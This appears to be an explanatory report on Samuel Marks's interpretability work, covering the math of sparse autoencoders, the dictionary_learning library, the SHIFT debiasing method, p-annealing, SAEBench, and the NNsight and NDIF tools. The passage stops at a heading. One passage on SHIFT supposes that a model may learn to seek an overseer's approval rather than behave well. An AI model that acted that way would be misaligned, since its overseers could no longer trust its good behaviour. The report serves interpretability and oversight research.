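# Samuel Marks's interpretability tools: dictionary_learning, NNsight and SAEBench

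## Sparse autoencoders and the research the tools were built for

Samuel Marks is an AI alignment researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The tools in this report come from his work in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. He began in pure mathematics. According to his home page, *Samuel Marks*, he finished a Harvard PhD on p-adic Hodge theory in May 2023, then became a postdoc under David Bau at Northeastern University. He now leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team. According to *Samuel Marks*, his profile at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, the team wants to oversee AI systems by checking the processes behind their behaviour for anything suspicious, since good behaviour alone may not show that nothing is wrong.

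Marks contributed much more to some of the three projects than to others. He and Aaron Mueller, a colleague in Bau's group, started dictionary_learning, a library for training sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that break a language model's internal numbers into more readable pieces. They announced it in late 2023 in *Some open-source dictionaries and dictionary learning infrastructure*. Adam Karvonen joined them later, and the README in Ecosyste.ms' *dictionary_learning* lists all three as developers.

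NNsight is a library for reading and changing a model's internals while it runs, and NDIF is a shared service that runs such experiments on very large models. Marks is the twelfth of twenty authors on *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced them. He had a larger role in SAEBench, a benchmark for SAEs. According to the author-contributions statement in *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), he was one of four people who designed the suite and chose its evaluations, and he and Neel Nanda supervised the project. Karvonen and Can Rager led it and trained the SAEs. Marks is not listed among those who implemented the individual metrics.

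The dictionary_learning code uses NNsight to collect its training data, and the SAEBench team adapted dictionary_learning's training algorithms.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each part of a layer outputs a vector of numbers, called its activation, for each token. Attention parts move information between tokens, while multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process each token separately. Both add their outputs to the residual stream, the running vector that later layers take as input. Marks and Mueller began with Pythia-70M, a small open-weight model in which each of these vectors has 512 numbers.

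A neuron, one coordinate of an activation, often responds strongly to texts with no single theme. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. One likely cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, a particular mixture of many neurons. This works as long as few concepts are present at once, but it means that every neuron takes part in many concepts.

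Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic tried training a model without superposition and found that its neurons could still be polysemantic. They explain why with an example of a single on-off neuron and four equally common situations, each with a different correct next token. The average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3 (about 0.8) if the neuron fires in only one situation, and ln 2 (about 0.7) if it fires in two. Training lowers the loss, so the neuron ends up with two meanings. They therefore left the model as it was and searched its activations for better directions after training.

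### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE takes an activation x, rewrites it as a longer list of numbers h, and tries to rebuild x from that list. In its basic form, as Karvonen and colleagues write it:

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

Each entry of h is the activation of one latent. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so each activation is either zero or positive. Each column of the matrix W_D is one latent's direction, and the reconstruction x̂ is the sum of these directions, weighted by the entries of h, plus a constant offset b_D. The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the L1 norm of h, the sum of its absolute values. Marks calls a trained SAE a dictionary, after dictionary learning, the older mathematical problem of finding such a set of directions.

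Some versions, including the one in Marks's research, subtract b_D from x before encoding it, which is equivalent to choosing a different b_E. More importantly, training holds every column of W_D at length 1. Otherwise the SAE could halve every number in h and double every column, which would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

A two-dimensional example shows how the L1 penalty favours sparse reconstructions. Suppose the activation is (3, 4) and the available unit directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can reconstruct the activation as 3(1, 0) + 4(0, 1), with two active latents and an L1 norm of 7, or as 5(0.6, 0.8), with one active latent and an L1 norm of 5. Both reconstructions are exact, so the loss is 7λ for the first and 5λ for the second, and training favours the second. If the model uses (0.6, 0.8) as its direction for some concept, the SAE has found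 that direction, whereas someone reading individual neurons would have seen only the values 3 and 4.

The L1 penalty also makes latents slightly too small. With λ = 0.1, the loss is slightly lower when that latent is 4.95 instead of 5, because the penalty falls by 0.005 while the squared error rises by only 0.0025.

Researchers use SAEs on the assumption that directions which give a sparse description are also ones a person can understand. The loss doesn't measure whether they are, and the assumption can fail. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an SAE of unlimited width could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly with one active latent per token and still offer no insight into the model.

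### L0 and loss recovered

L0, one of two numbers that summarise most SAEs, is the average number of latents active on a token, so a lower L0 means a sparser description. In the example above, L0 is 2 for the first way of writing (3, 4) and 1 for the other. Training usually penalises L1 instead, because L0 is a count that changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient.

Loss recovered measures how much of the model's ability to predict the next token survives when the SAE's reconstruction takes the place of the real activation. Karvonen and colleagues define it as

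(H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

where H_orig is the model's normal prediction loss, H* its loss with the reconstruction in place, and H₀ its loss when the activation is set to zero. Say the normal loss is 3.0, the loss with the activation deleted is 10.0, and the loss with the reconstruction is 3.35. The score is (3.35 − 10.0) / (3.0 − 10.0) = 0.95, so the SAE has recovered 95% of the loss.

That percentage makes an SAE look better than it is when deleting the activations it reconstructs would severely damage the model. Marks and Mueller's group later trained SAEs on Pythia-70M, including one for an attention output and one for the residual stream that both score 95%. The attention SAE raises the model's loss by only 0.01, while the residual stream SAE raises it by 0.58.

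### What was public in late 2023

On 4 October 2023, Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, a study of a transformer with a single layer and 512 MLP neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from that layer, and put browsable pages of the results online. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues had separately reached much the same method. A member of that group writes in *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* that both teams followed an earlier interim report by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and a third author.

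Cunningham's group had a public code repository, and Nanda had replicated Anthropic's result and shared training code and some trained weights. But Marks and Mueller lacked a set of dictionaries for the project they wanted to do, so they trained some on the MLP outputs of Pythia-70M, which has six layers. They released the dictionaries with their code, partly for reproducibility and partly because each dictionary takes effort to train. Marks called that first batch "decent, but not amazing". Others soon released more dictionaries, including those in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* in February 2024.

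### Tracing behaviour through latents

The research appeared in March 2024 as *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), which describes a way to find which latents cause a given behaviour. The paper calls latents "features". The conference version (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) added a larger model, Gemma-2-2B, for which it used SAEs that were already public.

Their method first writes each activation as the SAE's reconstruction plus whatever the SAE missed. The sum equals the original activation, so the model behaves exactly as before, but each latent is now a separate part of the computation that a researcher can change. Keeping the missed part matters because Marks and colleagues report that it accounts for 1–15% of the variance in Pythia's activations.

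The next step is to measure each latent's effect. Take the inputs "The teacher" and "The teachers", and let m be the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". Run the model on "The teacher", but give one latent the value it has on "The teachers". The resulting change in m is that latent's indirect effect:

IE = m(x_clean | do(a = a_patch)) − m(x_clean)

Doing this for every latent separately would take far too long. A faster method multiplies the gradient of m with respect to each latent by the change in that latent's value. This estimates all the effects at once from two forward passes and one backward pass. It underestimates effects in the earliest parts of the model, so the team instead averaged gradients over ten points between the two values. Latents with effects above a threshold, and the connections between them, make up the circuit.

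"Sparse Feature Circuits" first tested its circuits of SAE features on subject-verb agreement. A circuit was scored by how much of the model's performance remained when everything outside the circuit was set to its average value. About 100 nodes explained most of the performance in Pythia-70M, and about 500 did so in Gemma-2-2B. Circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 nodes in Pythia-70M and about 50,000 in Gemma-2-2B to explain half.

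These counts favor the latents, because some of the nodes are SAE errors, each of which is a whole vector rather than a single number. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair. When they removed the errors in the residual stream, performance fell badly. The comparison also depends on their definition of a neuron, which is any single coordinate of an activation, even where no nonlinearity comes before it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) takes the opposite view in its title, so the case against neurons is still in dispute.

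Human raters scored neurons and latents from Pythia-70M for interpretability on a scale from 0 to 100. Random neurons averaged 32.6, random latents 52.8, and latents from the circuit of a biography classifier 81.5. The raters were machine learning researchers with an interest in AI safety, which influenced the scores, according to the paper.

### SHIFT: removing a cue nobody labelled

That biography classifier was the test for SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming). Classifiers often learn to rely on the wrong cue. The usual remedies need labelled examples where the cue doesn't match the right answer, and sometimes there are none. Marks and colleagues give an example from AI safety. If a human overseer's approval and good behaviour always coincide in a model's training data, nobody can tell from the data which of them the model has learned.

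They built a small version of the problem from Bias in Bios, a data set of professional biographies. The training set held only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The test set held equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses. On top of each language model they trained a simple linear classifier to tell professors from nurses, and then applied SHIFT:

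1. Find the circuit behind the classifier's answers on the training set. It had 67 latents in Pythia-70M and 46 in Gemma-2-2B.
2. Inspect each latent by hand, using the texts that activate it and the words it promotes, and decide whether it bears on profession. The team rejected 55 of the Pythia latents and 43 of the Gemma ones. A latent for female-related words that also promoted "husband" and "née" had to go, while one that responded to "RN" and "nurse" stayed.
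3. Ablate the rejected latents, setting them to zero whenever the model runs.
4. Optionally, retrain the linear classifier on the same biased training set, with the ablations in place.

The table gives test-set accuracies in per cent. The gender columns show how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, so 50 is ideal. "Worst group" is the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

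| Method | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma | Worst group: Pythia | Worst group: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 67.7 | 87.4 | 81.9 | 24.4 | 18.2 |
| Random latents ablated | 61.8 | 67.3 | 87.5 | 82.3 | 24.4 | 18.0 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1 | 95.0 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 89.0 | 92.9 |
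| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 90.2 | 60.1 | 50.1 | 67.7 | 86.7 |
| Gender-linked neurons ablated | 75.5 | 65.1 | 73.2 | 84.3 | 41.5 | 5.6 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 95.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 91.9 | 93.1 |

The original classifier had mostly learned gender. After SHIFT and retraining, the classifiers for both models matched one trained on balanced data almost exactly, although their training data included no male nurses. In Gemma, the ablations also made the classifier worse at predicting profession, and retraining fixed this. Retraining did not bring back the gender cue because it used only activations from the ablated model.

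Neurons did much worse. The team gave up on inspecting them by hand because almost none were interpretable. Instead, they used the balanced labels, which SHIFT never sees, to pick the neurons most responsible for the gender signal. Even with that advantage, the method fell short in Pythia and made the Gemma classifier worse, because those neurons also carried information about profession.

The concept bottleneck is a stronger alternative to SHIFT. It restricts the classifier's input to how similar a biography is to twenty keywords, such as "hospital" and "tenure". It needs no SAE, and on Gemma it did much better than SHIFT without retraining, but worse than SHIFT with retraining. Choosing the keywords requires someone to specify the intended task in advance, whereas SHIFT requires a person to recognise what is irrelevant.

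It is harder to say whether a person would recognise it in a real case. The researchers who judged the latents had built the data set around gender, so they knew what might turn up. For Gemma, they also used the balanced data once, to choose the layer where the original classifier generalised worst and left the most room for improvement. They note that different annotators may label the same latent differently. SAEBench later adapted SHIFT into two automatic metrics that use no human annotator, Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) and Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP).

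## The dictionary_learning library and the Pythia sparse autoencoders

Marks and Mueller wrote their own code to train SAEs, mostly following the recipe of Bricken and colleagues, including decoder directions of length 1 and a procedure for reviving latents that never activate. That code became dictionary_learning, which other researchers have since used on chess models, image models and search engines.

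### A training run

The library's README, *Dictionary learning via sparse autoencoders on neural network activations* (Marks, Karvonen and Mueller), includes an example that trains an SAE on one MLP in Pythia-70M. The user loads the model through NNsight, picks the part of it to study and supplies a stream of text.

An object called the ActivationBuffer runs text through the model and keeps the activations from the chosen part in memory, up to a set limit (30,000 passages in the example). It draws batches from them at random and, once half have been used, processes new text to refill the buffer. Marks and Mueller took the idea from Nanda because they had no room to save the activations for their whole data set. At 512 numbers per token and four bytes per number, 800 million tokens would have needed about 1.6 terabytes for each layer.

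Each batch goes to a trainer, an object that holds one SAE and its training procedure. The trainer computes the loss and updates the weights with ConstrainedAdam, a version of the Adam optimiser that keeps every decoder direction at length 1. Several trainers can use the same buffer, so the language model doesn't have to run separately for each SAE.

Some latents stop activating on any input. The loss then gives them no gradient, so ordinary training can't bring them back. A trainer can periodically resample these dead latents by giving them new weights aimed at activations that the SAE reconstructs badly. Marks and Mueller found that Adam killed too many latents in the first few steps, before it had adjusted to the data. They fixed this by raising the learning rate gradually at the start. A commenter on *Some open-source dictionaries and dictionary learning infrastructure* recommended doing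 the same after each resampling, and Marks added that to the library.

The trainer can phase in the sparsity penalty in the same way. Another option rescales the activations to a standard size during training, which makes it easier to reuse settings across layers and models. The library builds the scaling into the SAE's weights before saving them, so the saved SAE works on unscaled activations.

### Adding new kinds of SAE

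The library separates an SAE's design, the formula that turns an activation into latents and back, from its training recipe, which covers the loss, the schedules and any resampling. This lets a new recipe reuse an existing design. The buffer and the evaluation code work with any design that can encode and decode an activation, so a researcher can try a new idea by writing a single file of about 350 lines, without changing the rest of the library.

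By early 2025 the library supported these types:

| Type | How it limits the number of active latents |
|---|---|
| Standard | An L1 penalty, as in the basic formula |
| Standard, "April Update" version | An L1 penalty that also counts the length of each direction, so lengths can vary |
| Gated | One calculation decides which latents are on, another how strongly |
| TopK | Only the k largest latents on each token stay on |
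| BatchTopK | Only the largest latents in a whole batch stay on, with an average of k per token |
| JumpReLU | Each latent has a learned threshold and is zero below it |
| Matryoshka | BatchTopK with nested groups of latents, so that the smaller groups must also reconstruct the activation by themselves |
| p-annealing | A penalty that moves closer to L0 during training, for standard or gated SAEs |

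The developers recommended BatchTopK as a default. In 2023, following a research update from Anthropic, Marks and Mueller had also tried replacing the L1 penalty with entropy, which produced latents that were either dead or active on nearly every input. That year, at Max Li's suggestion, they also trained a dictionary to predict an MLP's output from its input, which they called an "MLP stretcher". The results seemed decent, but they didn't pursue the idea. Other researchers later developed such dictionaries under the name transcoders.

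### p-annealing and the board-game study

Marks had a direct part in inventing p-annealing, which reduces the shrinking of latents that the L1 penalty causes. It replaces that penalty with

λ Σᵢ hᵢᵖ

where hᵢ is the activation of latent i. At p = 1 this is the L1 penalty. As p approaches 0, every positive hᵢᵖ approaches 1, and the sum becomes a count of active latents.

In the earlier example of the activation (3, 4), the L1 penalty was 1.4 times as large for two latents as for the single latent of 5. At p = 0.2, the penalties are about 2.57 and 1.38, a ratio of 1.86. Latents also shrink less at p = 0.2. With λ = 0.1, the L1 penalty reduced the single latent from 5 to 4.95. At p = 0.2, with λ raised to keep the total penalty the same, the latent settles at about 4.99.

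Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, explain why p should not start low. A lower p creates more poor solutions in which training can get stuck, as happened in their early experiments. They therefore held p at 1 for a while and then lowered it steadily to 0.2. As p changed, they used recent batches to adjust λ so that the overall strength of the penalty stayed about the same. With a fixed λ, the penalty was far too weak at the start and the results were worse than with a constant p.

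To test whether the SAEs had improved, the team needed a setting where they knew what the SAEs should find. They used two small language models, one trained on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million random games of Othello. Both models receive only lists of moves, but earlier research had shown that they represent the positions of the pieces internally. A researcher can therefore write down concepts in advance, such as "there is a knight on f3", and check every latent against the real board. The team trained more than 500 SAEs for each game on the residual stream after the sixth layer, and scored them in two ways.

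Coverage measures how well a single latent can match each concept. A concept's score is the best F1 that any latent achieves, where F1 combines how often the concept is present when the latent is active with how many of the concept's occurrences the latent catches. Coverage is the average of these scores over all concepts. Board reconstruction requires less of each latent. It takes the latents that are right at least 95% of the time about some piece on some square, then uses them together to rebuild the board in 1,000 new games.

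The best scores for the positions of pieces were:

| Score | SAE on a model with random weights | SAE on the trained model | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess: coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess: reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello: coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello: reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The random model's low scores show that the SAEs captured something the trained models had learned. Coverage is much lower than reconstruction partly because a latent for a common arrangement of several pieces can help rebuild the board without matching any one square. The probes had an advantage because they were trained on labelled boards, which the SAEs were not. The comparison still shows that nearly all the information was in the activations and that the SAEs missed some of it.

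Standard SAEs with p-annealing consistently beat those with a constant L1 penalty. They roughly matched the coverage of Gated SAEs, which need 50% more computation each time they run, though Gated SAEs recovered more of the model's loss on chess. SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 latents looked equally good on the older metrics, L0 and loss recovered, but the larger ones did better on both new board-game scores.

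These scores only work for board games, and the researchers chose the concepts themselves. Marks, the last author, helped design the scores. He also proposed p-annealing with Benjamin Wright and Claudio Mayrink Verdun, after Wright's first experiments with p below 1. Marks and Rager built and maintained the underlying training code.

### The Pythia-70M dictionaries

Marks and Mueller released three main sets of SAEs for Pythia-70M. The first two, 0_8192 and 1_32768, cover only the MLP outputs, with one SAE per layer. Each SAE has 8,192 latents in the first set and 32,768 in the second. Marks and Mueller trained both sets on about 800 million tokens from The Pile, a large public text dataset, and gave the larger SAEs an L1 penalty three times as strong.

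By February 2024 they had replaced these with a better set, 10_32768, trained on 2 billion tokens. It has 19 SAEs with 32,768 latents each: six for attention outputs, six for MLP outputs, and seven for the residual stream, including one for the embeddings that enter the first layer. "Sparse Feature Circuits" uses these SAEs for its Pythia results. The table gives figures for selected layers, using the library's numbering of the layers from 0 to 5.

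| Set and model part | Layer | L0 | Latents alive (%) | Loss recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0_8192, MLP | 0 | 10 | 99.8 | 98.4 |
| 0_8192, MLP | 3 | 175 | 58.8 | 90.2 |
| 0_8192, MLP | 5 | 235 | 67.2 | 97.2 |
| 1_32768, MLP | 0 | 3 | 17.4 | 94.6 |
| 1_32768, MLP | 3 | 40 | 22.6 | 76.5 |
| 1_32768, MLP | 5 | 44 | 13.0 | 93.1 |
| 10_32768, MLP | 0 | 5 | 40 | 99 |
| 10_32768, MLP | 3 | 160 | 25 | 94 |
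| 10_32768, MLP | 5 | 102 | 35 | 97 |
| 10_32768, attention | 3 | 169 | 13 | 93 |
| 10_32768, residual stream | 3 | 68 | 22 | 95 |

The low shares of living latents partly reflect the small sample used to measure them. For the 10_32768 set, Marks and colleagues count a latent as alive if it activates at least once in 8,192 tokens. A latent that activates on one token in 10,000 would fail that test 44% of the time, even though it might well represent something rare and specific.

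Marks called the first two sets "decent, but not amazing", and each had a different problem. In 1_32768, the penalty seemed too strong, so few latents were alive and the SAEs recovered much less of the loss. In the later layers of 0_8192, a cluster of latents activated very often, so too many latents were active at once. He suspected that humans could not interpret the latents in this cluster but that they helped greatly with reconstruction, making the statistics misleadingly good. The latents in 1_32768 seemed easier to interpret despite their worse scores, though he found it hard to tell.

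The third set was an improvement in some places. In layer 5, its MLP dictionary recovers the same share of the loss as the one in 0_8192 with fewer than half as many active latents. In layer 3, the gain is smaller and L0 is still 160. A commenter on the first post had found that an L0 above 100 was too high for Pythia-70M and gave mostly polysemantic latents. Nine of the 19 newer dictionaries exceed that level, including all six for attention. Marks thought that the attention and MLP dictionaries were pretty good and that the residual stream ones varied in quality.

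### A test of the high-frequency latents

In the comments on the first post, a reader asked what would happen to loss recovered if Marks removed the latents that activated too often. Marks tried this on the layer 3 dictionary from 0_8192, planning to delete the most frequently active latents until L0 fell below 40, the level of the layer 3 dictionary in 1_32768. He predicted that the result would be slightly worse than that dictionary and would recover about 72% of the loss.

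He deleted the 2,041 latents that activated on more than 3.8% of tokens, a quarter of the dictionary. L0 fell from 175 to just under 40, and loss recovered fell from 90.2% to 77.9%. The loss recovered was still higher than he had predicted and slightly higher than the 76.5% of the larger dictionary, which had become sparse during training.

The pruned dictionary reconstructed the activations less accurately than the larger one. Marks concluded that the frequent latents were disproportionately useful for reproducing parts of the activation that don't matter to the model's computation. This conclusion is less secure because it relies on comparing squared errors, and he later found that those in the post were wrong. He also suggested that training with too weak a penalty and pruning afterwards might be better than training with a strong one, but the evidence for this is a lead of 1.4 percentage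 points in a single layer. Nobody in the discussion checked whether the 6,151 remaining latents were easier to interpret than those of the larger dictionary, although Marks looked at four that activated less often than the cutoff. One responded to the line break after the "field of the invention" section of patents and another to the "is" in "this is". A third seemed to mark the ends of words in file and variable names, and the fourth looked very polysemantic.

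### The rebuild and the alternatives

In late 2024 and early 2025, Karvonen and others reworked the library. The release notes in *saprmarks/dictionary_learning* (2025) list new trainers, a test that runs the whole training process, and many bug fixes. The developers fixed JumpReLU training, corrected part of the TopK loss and made sure the learning-rate schedule advanced. They also switched the standard SAE to "the correct" reconstruction loss. The notes don't describe the old loss, but the board-game paper gives the library's error term as ‖x − x̂‖, without the usual square. The baseline that p-annealing beat therefore probably differed slightly from the standard SAE that Bricken and colleagues had described. The Pythia-70M dictionaries also predate these fixes.

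Version 0.1.0 of dictionary_learning was released on PyPI, the main index of Python packages, on 12 February 2025. The developers say that training six SAEs with about 16,000 latents each, on 200 million tokens from Gemma-2-2B, takes about six hours on one RTX 3090 graphics card, or $1.20. A student could therefore afford to test a new design against several old ones.

The library has two main alternatives. *SAELens* (Bloom and Chanin, 2024) provides training code, a large collection of SAEs ready to load, and tools for making pages that show what activates each latent. David Chanin also packaged dictionary_learning for PyPI, which can load JumpReLU SAEs from SAELens. EleutherAI's *sparsify* (2024) trains TopK SAEs and transcoders and is designed for very large models and data sets. It computes activations as needed instead of storing them on disk, which saves space but makes it slower to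 try many settings on the same data.

The dictionary_learning developers acknowledge that their library has fewer features than SAELens. It also can't spread training over several GPUs and lacks sparsify's specialised GPU code. They recommend it for experiments and new architectures, but it is less suited to training one large SAE on a very large model.

### Who uses it

Some researchers use the library to train new SAEs. An early example is *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), which acknowledges Marks and Rager's advice on the code. For *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), Pach, Karthik and colleagues copied the library into their project and applied it to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The SAE's latents were much more likely to respond to a single theme than CLIP's own neurons. The team could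 also steer what LLaVA, a chatbot that takes images, wrote about a picture by changing latents in the image encoder, without altering LLaVA itself.

For *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues made a fork, or modified copy, of the library that Marks and Mueller had started, adding crosscoders and a way to save activations for later use. A crosscoder is an SAE trained on two models at once, here a base model and the chat model made from it, to find out what chat training changed. With an L1 penalty, the crosscoder seemed to find 3,176 latents that existed only in the chat model, but most of these were artefacts of the penalty. A BatchTopK crosscoder largely avoided the problem. Using either crosscoder to make the base model's activations more like the chat model's closed 59% of the gap between the two models' predictions,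 and 78% over the first nine tokens measured in each answer. Much of the chat model's behaviour remained in what the crosscoders failed to reconstruct.

In *Xetrieval*, Cai, Bai and colleagues (2026) used the library to study search systems that rank documents by comparing vectors. They compared seven SAE types, including p-annealing, and chose TopK with 256 active latents as the best balance of accuracy and interpretability.

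Others download the Pythia-70M dictionaries without using the training code. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses the 10_32768 set to estimate how many features the model represents. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (November 2026) compares dictionaries from the same release with EleutherAI's newer TopK SAEs for Pythia. The Pythia-70M dictionaries are still useful almost three years after their release because the model is tiny and they cover every layer.

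SAELens had far more package downloads than dictionary_learning in about April 2025, when Ecosyste.ms' *pypi.org "sparse-autoencoders" keyword* counted 16,800 for the previous month against 194. The gap in use was probably much smaller, because for its first year people had to copy dictionary_learning from GitHub, and some, like Pach's group, kept a copy inside their own code. Their GitHub star counts were close, at 313 for SAELens and 253 for dictionary_learning. Researchers still use SAELens for large comparisons, including *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), which trains several SAE types at three sizes.

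Maintenance of dictionary_learning has been light since the rebuild. PyPI (2025) lists no version after 0.1.0. Work continued on GitHub for a time. An undated listing by SourcePulse, a directory of software projects, shows 322 stars and a commit from two weeks earlier, but no new issues or pull requests in the previous month. The PyPI package contains code from February 2025, and its buffer depends on NNsight, which has kept changing.

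## NNsight and NDIF: running experiments inside large models

Pythia-70M, the model used for Marks and Mueller's first dictionaries, needs about 140 MB of memory at two bytes per parameter. Llama 3.1 405B, the leading open-weight model of 2024, needs about 810 GB, far more than one graphics card holds. To change a few of its activations, a researcher must first get access to a cluster of cards and split the model across them.

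A researcher writes the experiment in Python with NNsight, and NDIF (the National Deep Inference Fabric) runs it on a cluster where large models are already loaded.

### Which models researchers studied in 2024

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues measured how far interpretability research lagged behind the best models. They selected the 184 works cited in a recent survey of the field, out of 411, that reported experiments on open-weight transformers. For each paper, they looked up the largest model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test where guessing scores about 25%. In 60.6% of the papers published since February 2023, that model scored below 40%, although much better open-weight models were available.

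In 2024 the median newly released model was 10.3 times as large as the median model in the research papers, up from 2.7 times in 2019 and 2020. The paper calls this a growing gap, but the ratio varied widely in the years between. It was 67.7 in one year and 4.8 in another.

The survey doesn't show why researchers chose small models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues plausibly suggest that engineering and cost were part of the reason. But small models also make experiments quicker and let researchers build on earlier results, so some researchers would probably have used them anyway.

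### The intervention graph

When a neural network runs, each operation takes in some values and produces new ones. Software such as PyTorch, on which NNsight is built, can represent this as a graph, with arrows running from values to operations and from operations to values. The paper's main idea is to write the experiment as a second, smaller graph and join it to the model's graph with two kinds of arrow:

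- A getter edge copies a value out of the model and into an operation in the experiment.
- A setter edge sends a value from the experiment back into one of the model's operations.

The combined graph must not contain a cycle. An experiment can read layer 5 and use the result to change layer 20, but it can't do the reverse in the same run, because layer 20's value depends on layer 5. The paper's formal condition is stricter than necessary. It forbids any path from an operation that the experiment changes to a value that the experiment reads. Applied to a whole experiment, that would rule out the paper's own example, which changes a layer and then looks at the model's output.

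In the published version, NNsight builds the graph while Python runs a `with model.trace(...)` block. Inside the block, the researcher works with stand-ins for the activations, and each operation on a stand-in adds a node to the graph. The model runs only when the block ends. During that run, NNsight deletes each intermediate value once no remaining operation uses it, unless the researcher has marked it with `.save()`.

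The usual alternative to NNsight is a PyTorch hook, a function that the researcher attaches to one part of a model on their own machine. According to the paper, any experiment that works with hooks can also be written in NNsight. Unlike hooks, NNsight can save the graph as text and send it to another computer, which can run it without the rest of the researcher's program.

### Making a model say "lie"

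The paper's first example changes three neurons in Llama-3.1-8B:

1. `LanguageModel(...)` prepares the model. At this stage NNsight needs only its structure and the shapes of its weights, so the researcher doesn't have to download the weights themselves.
2. `mlp = lm.model.layers[16].mlp.down_proj` selects the matrix that turns the neurons in layer 16's MLP into the MLP's output. The input to this matrix is the list of neuron values.
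3. Two more lines choose neurons 394, 5490 and 8929 and set the prompt to "The truth is the".
4. `with lm.trace(prompt, remote=True):` opens the block and tells NNsight to run it on NDIF.
5. `mlp.input[:, -1, neurons] = 10` sets the three neurons to 10. The colon means every prompt in the batch, and −1 means the last token. In the graph, this line becomes a getter, a selection of the three neurons and a setter.
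6. `out = lm.output.save()` keeps the model's output.
7. After the block, the code finds the highest-scoring next token and turns it back into text.

The result is "lie", where the unmodified model would have continued with "truth". This demonstrates the software, but it gives little reason to think that these three neurons represent falsehood in general, because the paper doesn't explain how they were found and reports no other prompts.

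A second example shows activation patching, which moves information between prompts. The researcher gives the model "The Colosseum is located in the city of" and "The Louvre is located in the city of" together. One line of code copies the output of layer 5 at the last token of "Colosseum" to the last token of "Louvre". The model then completes the Louvre sentence with "Rome" instead of "Paris". The indirect effects in "Sparse Feature Circuits" come from the same kind of swap, applied to single latents.

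### How many people share one model

With `remote=True`, NNsight sends the graph to NDIF's web server, which puts it in a queue for the requested model. A very large model is split across many graphics cards, each holding a slice of the weights. Every card receives the whole graph. When the experiment uses an activation that is spread over several cards, NDIF assembles the full activation, applies the researcher's operations and splits the result across the cards again. The researcher gets back only the values they saved.

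Anthropic had built an internal tool called Garçon for similar work, but it let researchers run any code on the model. One person's code could interfere with another's, so each user needed a separate copy. NDIF, as published, accepts only operations on an approved list and gives nobody direct access to the weights. Users can test a change to the weights by simulating it in the graph, which leaves the shared copy untouched.

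Users share the model by taking turns. In a test with up to 100 simulated users of Llama-3.1-8B, the median wait grew roughly in proportion to the number of users. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues planned to combine several users' requests in a single run.

### How fast it was

The team timed activation patching on batches of 32 sentences, first on a cluster node with four H100 graphics cards and then through NDIF. The table shows some of the times in seconds.

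| Model | Loading: cluster | Loading: NDIF | One request: cluster | One request: NDIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| OPT-2.7B | 1.87 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| OPT-13B | 5.97 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| OPT-66B | 23.70 | 0.42 | 1.89 | 2.74 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 43.62 | 0.70 | 1.99 | 2.37 |

NDIF saves loading time because the model is already in memory, but each request takes longer. The paper states that remote execution becomes faster at about 3 billion parameters. In its figures, however, requests are slower on NDIF at every model size. Counting both loading and a single request, NDIF is faster from 1.3 billion parameters.

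NDIF's advantage also shrinks as an experiment goes on. For OPT-66B, it saves about 23 seconds at the start but takes 0.85 seconds longer per request, so using one's own cluster would be faster overall after 28 requests. For Llama-3.1-70B, it would take 114 requests. These timings matter most to researchers who have a choice, since the cluster version requires four H100s.

The team also compared NDIF with Petals, a service that spreads a model over volunteers' computers. The two were about equally fast at ordinary text prediction. NDIF was much faster at activation patching, though the paper shows this only in a chart. Petals had to send the activations to the user's computer for editing and back, while NDIF edited them on the server.

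On a researcher's own hardware, NNsight was about as fast as similar libraries. Patching Llama-3.1-8B took 0.34 seconds with NNsight, 0.33 with TransformerLens and 0.35 with both pyvene and baukit. TransformerLens took about three times as long to load a model, probably because it converts the weights to a standard format. The paper recommends choosing among these libraries by features and ease of use.

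### Marks's part and his hope for Claude

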